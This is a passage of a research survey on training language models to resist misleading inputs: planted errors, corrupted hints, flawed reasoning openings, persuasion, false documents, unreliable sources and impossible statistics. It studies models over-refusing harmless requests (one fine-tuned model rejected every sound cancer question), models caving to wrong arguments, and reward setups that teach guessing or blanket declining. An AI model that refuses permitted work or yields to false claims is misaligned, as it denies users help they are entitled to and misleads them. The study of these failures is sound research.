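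The MIRA paper doesn't compare MIRA with ordinary reinforcement learning on MMMU-Pro, HallusionBench or FREAK, so MIRA's gains there may have little to do with misleading context. PAPO, another reinforcement learning method applied to the same starting model, scored slightly higher than MIRA on MMMU-Pro (41.1%) and FREAK (31.1%).

In the ablations, planting errors in the description and rewarding right answers, with nothing else, did no better than ordinary training. Yin and colleagues explain that the model learned to skip the false description and answer straight from the image, which earned full reward. The triggers seem to have improved results by getting the model to compare the description with the image.

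Presenting the errors as the model's own words may matter less than Yin and colleagues suggest. When they instead put the false description in the user's message, with a warning that it might be wrong, the model averaged 55.5% on the four mathematics tests. Presenting the errors as the model's own words gave 55.1%. Neither version used triggers, so the placement alone made no clear difference. MIRA without its correction reward scored higher, at 56.7%, but it did use triggers.

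Problem difficulty, rather than doubt, could also explain the gains. GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. A planted error makes an easy problem hard again, so far fewer groups had identical rewards under MIRA. Wu and Raghunathan's solver may have benefited similarly, though their problems were initially too hard rather than too easy.

### Rechecking more, and sometimes wrongly

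The trained model did get better at handling planted errors. On a controlled set of inputs, its accuracy with a false description rose from 19.5% to 50.7%. Its accuracy on clean problems also rose, from 43.5% to 68.7%, so much of the first gain is probably general improvement. Yin and colleagues compared MIRA only with the untrained model on this test, so it isn't clear how much ordinary training would have improved resistance to these errors.

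The trained model also didn't always recheck on its own. On 500 other misleading inputs, it reconsidered something in 42% of its responses and answered 42% of the inputs correctly. With a trigger added at test time, it reconsidered something in 90% of its responses and answered about 55% of the inputs correctly.

On MathVerse, one of the mathematics tests, the MIRA model reflected on 15.8% of the clean problems, compared with 8.9% for the model with ordinary training. It made 42 false corrections in 3,940 problems, while the other model made 12. More frequent reflection explains only part of this difference, because the share of reflections that ended in a false correction was also higher, at nearly 7% compared with about 3%. The harm was still small next to the benefit, because the MIRA model's overall accuracy on MathVerse was 2.3 points higher. On MathVista, the models made too few false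 corrections to compare (three and two out of 1,000).

A model could also become over-skeptical in a way these tests wouldn't detect. Every description that Yin and colleagues planted was false, and the original problems had none, so a model could learn to distrust any description in that position. To check for this, they would need to plant accurate descriptions and see whether the model still used them.

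### Learning despite bad hints

A model can tolerate some misleading material in training even when the training isn't designed for that purpose. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a model hints to help it with hard mathematics problems during reinforcement learning. The hints came from correct solutions. The model got at most three per problem and lost one after every two times it practiced that problem. The tests had no hints.

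To see how fragile the method was, Fang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the hints in several ways.

| Nemotron-1.5B, accuracy without hints at test time (%) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.0 | 88.5 |
| Trained with clean hints | 54.5 | 91.3 |
| Trained with half of the hints corrupted | 52.8 | 90.3 |
| Trained with contradictory hints | 50.6 | 88.9 |

Contradictory hints preserved about 60% of the gain on AIME 2024 but almost none of the gain on MATH-500. Training didn't collapse, probably because following a bad hint rarely leads to a right answer and so rarely earns a reward. The hints were also removed from each problem after at most six rounds of practice.

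Ordinary reinforcement learning without hints might have produced the same gain. Fang and colleagues didn't report that comparison for Nemotron, but for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ordinary training gained 8.6 points on AIME 2024, also about 60% of the 14.7 points gained with their method. Contradictory hints may therefore have been roughly as good as none, much as MIRA's planted errors without triggers were. A reward for right answers seems to teach a model to work around bad material, which limits the damage but doesn't by itself improve reasoning. No test contained a bad hint, so the experiment also doesn't show that the trained model would resist one.

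### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Planted material can also be a line of reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing how strongly reasoning models follow the opening of a response. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 89.8% of the MATH-500 problems on its own, but 82.8% when it had to continue from the opening of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The small model's score rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued from the large model's opening. Following an opening is therefore often useful, and a model that learned to distrust every opening would lose large gains like this one.

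Their training method, RECAP, applies this to safety. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful requests, the model's reasoning began with up to 500 planted words that favored complying, and for half of the harmless ones, it began with planted reasoning that favored refusing. The reward depended on the final response, so the model had to abandon the planted reasoning to do well. The control was reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts with no planted reasoning.

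The first two columns below give the share of harmless requests that the model helped with. XSTest and FORTRESS are test sets, and each score is the mean of three runs.

| Score (%) | XSTest | FORTRESS, harmless requests | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, before training | 90.4 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.0 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama-8B, RECAP | 91.9 | 91.8 | 83.6 |
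| Qwen-14B, before training | 96.0 | 95.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-14B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen-14B, RECAP | 96.8 | 97.6 | 90.0 |

(Both are versions that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length.)

Ordinary safety training made the Llama model refuse many more harmless requests, and RECAP avoided this. The RECAP model was also safer, giving safe responses to 88.8% of the disguised harmful requests in one test, compared with 72.9% for the control. Changing the threshold for refusing can't produce both improvements, so the model must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen-14B had little over-refusal to remove.

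It mattered whether the flawed reasoning leaned toward helping or refusing. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues planted flawed reasoning only in the harmful requests, so the model practiced abandoning plans to help but never plans to refuse. As they raised the share of harmful requests with a flawed opening, the model became less helpful on harmless ones.

None of the mathematics problems had a flawed opening, so the mathematics scores measure transfer. RECAP beat ordinary training by 1.4 and 1.2 points on MATH-500, a difference of six or seven problems. On GSM8K, it led by 0.01 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen. These results suggest that RECAP doesn't harm mathematical reasoning, but they are only weak evidence that learning to recover from bad reasoning about safety improves reasoning elsewhere. Peng and colleagues leave flawed openings in mathematics to future work, partly because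 it is hard to tell which mistakes would be useful for training.

### Resisting and accepting persuasion

When somebody disputes a model's answer, the model can doubt either the challenge or its own answer. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to doubt the challenge, their own answer, or both.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues generated their training data by having two small models argue about trivia questions. At each turn a model produced several replies, some stubborn and some agreeable. Each reply got a point if it gave the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers paired replies from the same point in the conversation that gave different answers, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. The resist-only version learned from pairs in which holding firm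 was better, the accept-only version from pairs in which giving way was better, and the balanced version from equal numbers of both.

In half of the test conversations, the model started with the right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one, while in the other half the partner was right.

| Average of three models, accuracy (%) | Partner is wrong | Partner is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
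| Untrained | 35.6 | 62.1 | 48.9 |
| Accept-only | 30.1 | 62.1 | 46.1 |
| Resist-only | 56.7 | 18.5 | 37.6 |
| Balanced | 65.0 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

The untrained models hardly distinguished good arguments from bad ones. They ended with the wrong answer in 64% of conversations where the partner argued for it, and with the right answer in 62% of conversations where the partner argued for that answer. Training models only to resist persuasion improved their results by 21 points when the partner was wrong but worsened them by 44 points when the partner was right. Training them only to accept persuasion made them slightly easier to mislead and no better at accepting corrections. Balanced training improved results by 29 points when the partner was wrong, without worsening them when the partner was right.

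When an opponent argued for misinformation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave in 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training. Resist-only training would therefore have looked best on a test made only of false claims, but it made the model much worse in other ways. In some runs the model declined to answer questions at all, and its average accuracy on trivia before any challenge fell from 73.1% to 43.9%.

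Balanced training left the model's accuracy before any challenge essentially unchanged, at 73.2%. When a user then replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73.4%. The training therefore protected right answers very effectively but showed no sign of improving the model's first answers, even on the kind of question it had trained on.

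The skill of responding to a partner did carry over to a new subject. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one on commonsense questions. Without balanced training, the pair averaged 78.5% after discussion if the small model spoke first and 73.2% if the large one did. When the large model had this training, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. The training removed most of the effect of speaking order, but again it did not make the large model more accurate before the discussion.

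In their analysis of the trained 8-billion-parameter model, the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would change its answer. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to use knowledge it already had, which would help less with claims about subjects it knows nothing about.

### True, false and irrelevant documents

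Search tools raise a similar problem. The standard design, retrieval-augmented generation, adds search results to the model's input. Models tend to repeat errors in those results, even when they would have answered correctly from memory.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method, Knowledgeable-R1, that trains models on an equal mix of true and false documents. For each question, the model writes some answers with the documents and some from memory alone. If an answer from memory is right, training also makes the model more likely to give that answer when the documents are present. The method reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory so that the model doesn't stop relying on memory too early.

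The control was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training data and the same number of attempts, but with the documents always present. The researchers used other question sets, including a Chinese pharmacists' exam, for the tests with irrelevant or partly relevant documents.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy (%) | True documents | False documents | Irrelevant documents | Partly relevant documents |
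|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, question only | 28.0 | 28.0 | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| Untrained, with documents | 68.8 | 10.9 | 62.2 | 16.4 |
| SFT | 74.8 | 22.6 | 66.6 | 24.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3 | 24.2 | 66.5 | 24.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 67.6 | 27.0 |

Ordinary training on the mixture more than doubled accuracy with false documents, but the model still did worse than the untrained model did with no documents. Compared with ordinary training, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 12.7 points higher with false documents and 1.1 points lower with true ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 8.2 points higher with false documents and 2.1 points lower with true ones.

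The hardest case for a model that trusts its memory is a true document that contradicts that memory. The researchers tested this with questions that the Qwen model had answered incorrectly without documents. On the set with several conflicting statements per question, Knowledgeable-R1 used the true document to answer correctly 69.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. (The paper labels this as the multi-step set, but the scores match the other one.) On simpler questions, Knowledgeable-R1 did slightly better, at 73.1% to 72.0%. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore still accepted most corrections from a document. However, some of these questions probably concern things the Qwen model didn't know, and accepting a document is easier when there is no firm memory to overrule.

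On the same two sets, when the model's memory was right and the document was false, Knowledgeable-R1 answered correctly 79.6% and 66.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% and 62.5% for ordinary training. That is a gain of 33 points on the first set, alongside a loss of three, and a gain of 3.5 points on the second, with no loss.

False documents usually make up less than half of real search results, so a model trained on an equal mix of true and false documents might be too suspicious in use. But even when only 1% of the training documents were false, Knowledgeable-R1 still beat ordinary training on false test documents. The researchers could also close the gap on true documents by giving document-based answers more weight in training, while keeping most of the resistance to false ones. Developers can therefore partly choose how much a model trusts its documents.

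These experiments mainly test recall. The model resists a false document because it already knows the correct answer, not because it judges who wrote the document or how good its evidence is. The experiments therefore show little about whether such training improves reasoning. The best evidence of transfer comes from two sets of multi-step questions that the training didn't include. Knowledgeable-R1 scored about four points higher than ordinary training on one set with both Qwen and Llama. On the other set, it scored 0.3 points higher with Qwen and 1.9 points lower with Llama.

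*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports worse results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In its experiments with distracting context, SFT lowered performance in all but one setting, and the researchers attribute the drop to forgetting. One of the models they trained, from DeepSeek, already reasoned at length, so it probably had more reasoning ability to lose through imitation than the instruction-tuned Qwen model in the document experiments.

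Reinforcement learning helped models resist distracting context, but the benefit was limited when training rewarded only the final answer, because models often earned the reward without filtering out the distractions. Adding a reward for identifying the useful information in the input worked better. Similarly, in the MIRA ablations, the model could earn full reward while ignoring the planted description, and its scores improved when training encouraged it to address the error directly.

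## Evidence on scrutiny of sources and arguments

The models that resisted false documents mostly did so because they already had the right answer. A model without it can still check whether the source is trustworthy or whether what it says is coherent. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) takes this distinction from "Epistemic vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010), an article on how people evaluate what others tell them. The two checks can give different results, for example when a reliable newspaper prints figures that don't add up to the stated total.

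### Learning to lay out an argument

An argument is hard to check when some of its premises are unstated. For example, "His dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious" assumes that one dog's bite is enough to show that all dogs are vicious, which is obviously false once it is written down.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, trained models to do this kind of rewriting, in which the model reads an argument and lists its stated and unstated premises, followed by the conclusion they support. To make the training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstructed each argument and translated it into formal logic. A program then checked that the conclusion followed and removed premises the proof didn't need. Claude also judged whether the result was accurate, complete and free of padding, and tried again if it wasn't. The 3,175 arguments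 came from debate handbooks, newspaper debates and language models. They had eight premises on average, and about 41% of the premises were unstated.

Ryu and colleagues trained a base model to reconstruct arguments, then trained it on each test's task. They also trained an already instruction-tuned model to reconstruct arguments and tested it without further training.

Three of the seven tests involve judging the quality of arguments. The other four involve deciding whether a conclusion adds anything to its premises, identifying the unstated premise an argument needs, deciding whether a legal argument is correct, and working out what follows from a short passage (ReClor, a logical reasoning test).

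| Average score on seven tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on each test's own task | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| First trained on the arguments' text | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| First trained on free-form analyses of the arguments | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| First trained on reconstructions | 67.2 | 68.8 |

(The averages mix accuracy with F1, a score that balances misses against false alarms, so they are only a rough summary.)

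All of these versions trained for the same number of steps, so the gains of 3.6 and 2.4 points don't come from extra training. The comparison with free-form analyses is less controlled, because a different model wrote those.

The largest gains were on the legal test, where the smaller model rose from 47.2 to 58.5. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 65.4 on that test without this training, and training it on reconstruction lowered its score to 61.8. On ReClor, probably the closest of the seven to general reasoning, the smaller model rose from 74.1% to 79.0%, but training on the arguments' text alone had already raised it to 78.3%. The larger model gained about one point.

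With the second training order, the average score rose by 1.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 3.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. More than half of the 3.0-point gain came from a single test of argument quality.

All seven tests are about arguments, and none covers mathematics, code or science. The results are therefore decent evidence that skill in one way of analyzing arguments can transfer to another, but they don't show a general improvement in reasoning.

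Less faithful reconstructions gave smaller gains, whereas critique fine-tuning worked even when many of the critiques were faulty. Adding fallacious arguments to the training data made the results worse, so Ryu and colleagues left them out of the main experiments. The version that worked best had therefore practiced understanding arguments rather than finding their flaws. They think the fallacious arguments hurt the results because the tests contain few fallacies. That would fit a model that had become too ready to find fault, but the average scores don't show which kind of error increased.

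### Learning whom to trust

The easiest way to help a model judge sources is to label them. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, cite earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made credibility labels improved models' answers. Adila and colleagues replace the hand-made labels with estimates based on how far documents agree. They convert each document into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and assume that an ideal true document would lie close to most of the retrieved ones. If *δ* is the average squared distance between two documents, the distance of document *i* from the truth is

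*e*ᵢ = ½ (*δ*ᵢⱼ + *δ*ᵢₖ − *δ*ⱼₖ)

where *j* and *k* are two other documents. The credibility score is 1/*e*ᵢ.

With these labels in the prompt, Mistral 7B's average accuracy on four sets of questions rose from 59.3% to 63.4%. Some of that gain may come from generating several answers and keeping the most typical one. A version that used the scores to adjust the model's attention, and generated only one answer, reached 61.4%. Neither version trains the model. The method fails when most of the documents are wrong, because it then penalizes the correct ones.

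A source's past record is a better guide, if the model can learn to use it. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question after seeing answers from peer models. It also sees the peers' answers from five earlier rounds, but not which answers were correct, so it has to work out which peers were reliable.

Zhou and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They then changed the peers' behavior at test time.

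| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on mathematics (%) | Peers give only answers | Peers also show reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Peers behave as before | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| The reliable and unreliable peers swap roles | 62.2 | 81.1 |
| Both peers are wrong | 5.4 | 48.7 |

If the model had relied on the peers' records, it should have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answers when the roles swapped. Its scores fell only moderately, so it was mostly judging the current answers. It also depended heavily on having a good answer to choose. When both peers were wrong, it did worse than a copy trained without peers, which scored 64.9%.

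Their solution separates the two judgments. In the first step, the model sees only the earlier rounds, names the most trustworthy peer, and is rewarded for naming the right one. In the second step, it sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own notes about the peers. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1% when peers gave only answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when they showed their reasoning. However, a model can get a perfect score just by copying the reliable peer, and the percentages suggest that the test had only 37 problems.

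The separation seems essential. When the model did everything in one step, adding a reward for naming the reliable peer lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%. It had learned to guess the peer from clues in the current answers.

In a harder test, one of four peers gave correct solutions and the other three gave solutions with small planted errors. On 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% with the two-step method and 78.9% when trained without the peers' records. On 40 GPQA questions, the scores were 70.0% and 62.5%, a difference of three questions. The models always had a reliable peer to consult in these tests, so the gains are not evidence that they became better at reasoning alone.

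When the historically reliable peer gave a wrong answer, models using the two-step method did much worse. The drop was more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash, which used the method without training. A model that pays more attention to who is speaking can be more easily misled when a trusted source is wrong.

A model also has to judge whether a source that is reliable on one subject should be trusted on others. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six released models the records of two fictional villagers who forecast the river's level. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave the better forecaster's new forecasts more credence, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. Five also gave that villager's claims about natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, 18 to 30 points more credence. But when the explanation involved spirits, the better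 record added at most six points.

This gap could arise partly because the models already considered the spiritual claims almost impossible. When Guan set the story in a village where spirits exist, the gap closed for only one of the five models. Limiting trust in this way may be sensible, since accuracy in forecasting a river is little evidence of knowledge about ghosts. But a model trained to use sources' track records on quiz questions might not apply that skill to other kinds of claim.

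### Judging a source without acting on the judgment

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with real news sources. Each model answered a numerical question, read that a named source had given a figure that was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and then answered again. A sensible reader would move further toward a figure from a more reliable source, but the models hardly did. The rank correlation between a source's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer was 0.06 at best (1 would be perfect and 0 no relation). Larger and newer models were better at moving toward the truth, but no better at taking reliability into account.

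This could be because the models don't know which sources are reliable, or because they know but don't use that knowledge. To distinguish these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each source before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with published measures of reliability. The size of the change then correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings and at 0.09 with the published measures. The models therefore misjudged many sources and acted only partly on their own judgments.

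The experiment doesn't show that this made the models less accurate. Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned true and false figures to sources regardless of the sources' reliability, so paying more attention to the source would not have helped a model get more answers right. This design separated the two influences, but in real life reliable sources are right more often.

### Impossible statistics in a realistic discussion

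Pradhan and Goley studied the same problem with the content of a claim. They ran more than a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 and GPT-5.4. In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity, then gave its own estimate. The three scenarios concerned a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

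The sources are a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst. Only the analyst's presentation varies. In the retention scenario, the analyst might state that 75% of customers stay, or might describe a study of 2,400 accounts, with or without statistics. The version with valid statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%, while the impossible version gives 74.97% to 75.03%, which would take a sample of about eight million accounts. Other versions describe a method that sounds technical but doesn't suit the question.

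To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley use a source preference index:

index = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's and *c* is the average of the other sources. If the analyst gives 75% and the other three sources give 45%, 48% and 45%, then *c* is 46%. A model scores 0 if it ignores the analyst and answers 46%, 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure of 75%, and 0.5 if it answers 60.5%.

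When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the index averaged about 0.11 for a bare claim, 0.56 for a sound method with valid statistics, and 0.51 for the same method with impossible ones. Most of the influence came from the description of the method, which was identical in the last two cases. To isolate the effect of the figures, Pradhan and Goley compared both with the same description without statistics:

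(index with impossible statistics − index with none) / (index with valid statistics − index with none) ≈ 0.74

The impossible figures therefore added about 74% as much influence as valid figures did. They should have added none, since an impossible statistic is no better than a missing one.

The models weren't easily impressed by technical language in general. An unsuitable method gave the analyst little more influence than a bare claim.

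### Could the models have spotted the flaw?

For comparison, Pradhan and Goley showed the models the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The next table shows how often the models named the specific flaw in that review and how much influence the analyst had in the chat. Influence is the analyst's share of the total for all four sources, so an equal share would be 25%. Unlike the 74% figure, it includes chats in which some sources agreed with the analyst.

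| Average of six models (%) | Retention | Advertising | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the flaw when shown the claim alone | 98.7 | 7.7 | 77.5 |
| Analyst's influence, no statistics | 42.0 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| Analyst's influence, valid statistics | 59.5 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| Analyst's influence, impossible statistics | 47.3 | 78.8 | 79.3 |

In the advertising scenario, the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The models rarely noticed that the reported value was impossible, even when they saw the claim alone. They therefore missed the error in the chat mostly because they lacked the skill to spot it, not because they failed to use that skill.

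The models did use some of their skill on the retention flaw, which is the easiest. By this measure, the impossible interval added about 30% as much influence as the valid one. For Opus and Sonnet, it had no more influence than providing no statistics.

The disease scenario is the clearest case of models not using a skill they have. The analyst reports a correlation of 0.97, although measurement error limits it to about 0.75. Five of the six models named this flaw in at least 75% of reviews, but in the chat the analyst swayed all five more with the impossible correlation than with a valid one of 0.71. They apparently treated a higher number as better evidence.

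Five of the models expose their written reasoning, and in it they questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of the retention chats. In the other scenarios, they questioned the figures in at most 6.3% of chats. When they did question the retention figures, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three quarters of the time. In one case, OLMo called the precision unrealistic and suggested that the analyst might have manipulated the analysis, but then adopted the analyst's exact estimate.

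The test with the claim alone may overstate the models' skill for two reasons. First, it asked the model to act as a statistical reviewer and find problems, whereas the chat asked only for an estimate, so the request changed as well as the number of sources. Second, all six models criticized every valid claim they reviewed. They could usually name the right flaw when there was one, but the fact that they criticized a claim did not show that it was flawed.

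### What a checklist changes

Pradhan and Goley then added instructions to the chat. Telling the models to think critically about all sources had no useful effect. Telling them to check that the statistics were consistent lowered the index by an average of 0.14 for impossible figures, but also by 0.10 for valid ones.

The most detailed instruction was a checklist of exactly the faults in the experiment. The model had to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether a correlation exceeded what measurement allows, and whether the method suited the study, and to discount any source that failed.

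| Source preference index | Impossible figures, no checklist | Impossible figures, checklist | Valid figures, no checklist | Valid figures, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
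| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trusted the impossible figures much less, but they also trusted valid figures less. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, which is a reasonable concern for Sonnet because its trust in valid figures fell by 0.30.

However, the description seems too pessimistic overall. The gap in trust between valid and impossible figures widened for all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. The checklist therefore made the models better at telling the two apart, in addition to changing their general trust in the analyst, which rose for some models and fell for others. GPT-5.4 lost hardly any trust in valid figures. The more serious limitation is that writing such a checklist requires knowing in advance which faults to expect.

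### Having a skill and using it

A model can have the skill to critique its inputs and not use it, so a test of the skill alone overstates how far it transfers. Even if critique training raised a model's score at reviewing statistics from 50% to 98%, the model might still give bad statistics nearly full weight when asked to summarize the evidence. Most tests of verification have this weakness because their prompts request a verdict, which makes it clear that checking is the task.

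A better test would hide the flaw in material for some other task and never mention checking. It would also include a matching version without the flaw, as Pradhan and Goley's test does. Some of the training experiments, such as *JudgeRLVR* and the original critique fine-tuning study, meet part of this standard because they tested models on solving problems without asking for a critique. But those problems contained no planted flaws, so they don't show whether the models would check what they read.

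Having models judge their sources in a separate step seems to help. In Zhou and colleagues' study, models used their peers' records better when they had to assess the peers first. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, rating sources first made models somewhat more responsive to reliability. Neither result shows that a model would take this step unprompted.

### Whether post-training closes the gap

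OLMo's developers released versions from several stages of its training, so Pradhan and Goley could see when these habits appeared. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between pairs of responses, and two rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The table gives the difference in the index between sound and unsound presentations, so a higher number means better discrimination.

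| OLMo 3 | Suitable vs. unsuitable method | Valid vs. impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference training | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| RLVR, first round | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| RLVR, second round | 0.61 | 0.06 |

RLVR made the model noticeably better at discounting unsuitable methods but barely affected how it treated impossible numbers. The last two values in the right-hand column are reliably above zero, so there was a small improvement. The results cover only one model family, and the averages include the advertising flaw, which models seldom recognize.

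Pradhan and Goley also looked for these distinctions in the activations of Qwen and OLMo. They trained simple classifiers on one scenario and tested them on another. When the claim appeared alone, the classifiers separated valid from impossible statistics well, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In the chat they scored only 0.52 and 0.56. But a classifier trained and tested within the retention scenario still scored 0.995 for OLMo, so the model had not lost the information altogether. It seems to have lacked a signal for impossible statistics that applied across subjects.

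They argue that ordinary RLVR teaches a model to reason from the numbers in a question but not to check them. On a typical mathematics problem, a model earns reward by accepting what the problem states. They suggest that closing the gap may require training data with some invalid premises, so that the model has to verify premises before using them.

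## Experiments on false premises, unanswerable questions and over-refusal

Several groups have tried what Pradhan and Goley suggest and trained models on flawed questions. A question might contain a false assumption, which the model should correct, or lack information needed to answer it, in which case the model should decline.

Each of these experiments needs a test set of flawed questions and a test set of sound questions that resemble them. The training data also needs sound questions that resemble the flawed ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions about cancer that contained a false assumption. Their cancer dataset had no answers for sound questions, so they took the sound examples from a set of school science questions. The model could therefore fit the training data perfectly by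 rejecting every question about cancer. On new cancer questions with a false assumption, the trained model corrected the assumption 89% of the time, compared with 1% before training. But it also rejected all 100 sound cancer questions, while the original model had rejected none.

Flawed questions are also a minority in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13. They scored how well models handled premises on a scale of 1 to 5. If 13% of cancer questions were flawed, the original model would average 4.5 and the fine-tuned one 1.4. The fine-tuned model would do better only if more than 55% of the questions were flawed. These averages treat a missed false belief and a needless correction as equally bad, but missing a false belief about cancer could do more harm.

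### The hallucination tax

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make models worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. The other three models declined 1% or less after training. Every training problem had an answer, so a guess sometimes earned a reward but "I don't know" never did.

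The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for example by deleting a condition or making one vague. In one problem, the task is to find the number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers, but the unanswerable version omits where the list starts. After ordinary training, a model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. After training on the mixture, it noted that the start and the length were both unknown and declined to answer.

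| Ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable problems (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable mathematics | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Accuracy on five sound mathematics tests | 52.8 → 50.0 | 53.4 → 49.8 | 49.4 → 47.2 | 33.8 → 31.8 |

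In the second row, the mathematical training appears to transfer strongly to unrelated factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Shi and colleagues used only unanswerable factual questions, so these results can't distinguish better judgment from a greater readiness to decline.

Accuracy in mathematics fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points. This drop includes needless refusals of problems that the model would have solved, but not of problems that it would have got wrong anyway. Refusals may not explain the whole drop, because the smallest model lost 2.2 points even though it hardly learned to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Some of the loss could be noise or the effect of having fewer solvable problems to practice on. In a manual check, 87% of the modifications o3-mini made to create unanswerable problems were correct, so training may also have rewarded some refusals of problems that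 did have an answer.

Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect, but 10% was enough to have one on the three larger models, and 30% on the smallest. Compared with including none, making half the problems unanswerable lowered accuracy on sound problems from 55% to about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to about 25% for Llama. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% at every share.

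### When declining pays

The reward helps to explain this. A model earned 1 for solving a sound problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else, so a needless refusal cost no more than a wrong answer. Let *u* be the share of unanswerable problems and *p* the share of sound problems that the model can solve. Then

average reward for always answering = (1 − *u*)*p*

average reward for always declining = *u*

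When 10% of problems are unanswerable, always declining earns more than always answering only if the model solves fewer than 11% of the sound problems. When 30% are unanswerable, that threshold rises to 43%. At 50%, always declining earns at least as much as always answering, however good the model is. A model that can tell the two kinds of problem apart will do better than either policy, but a larger share of unanswerable problems still pushes it toward declining when it is unsure.

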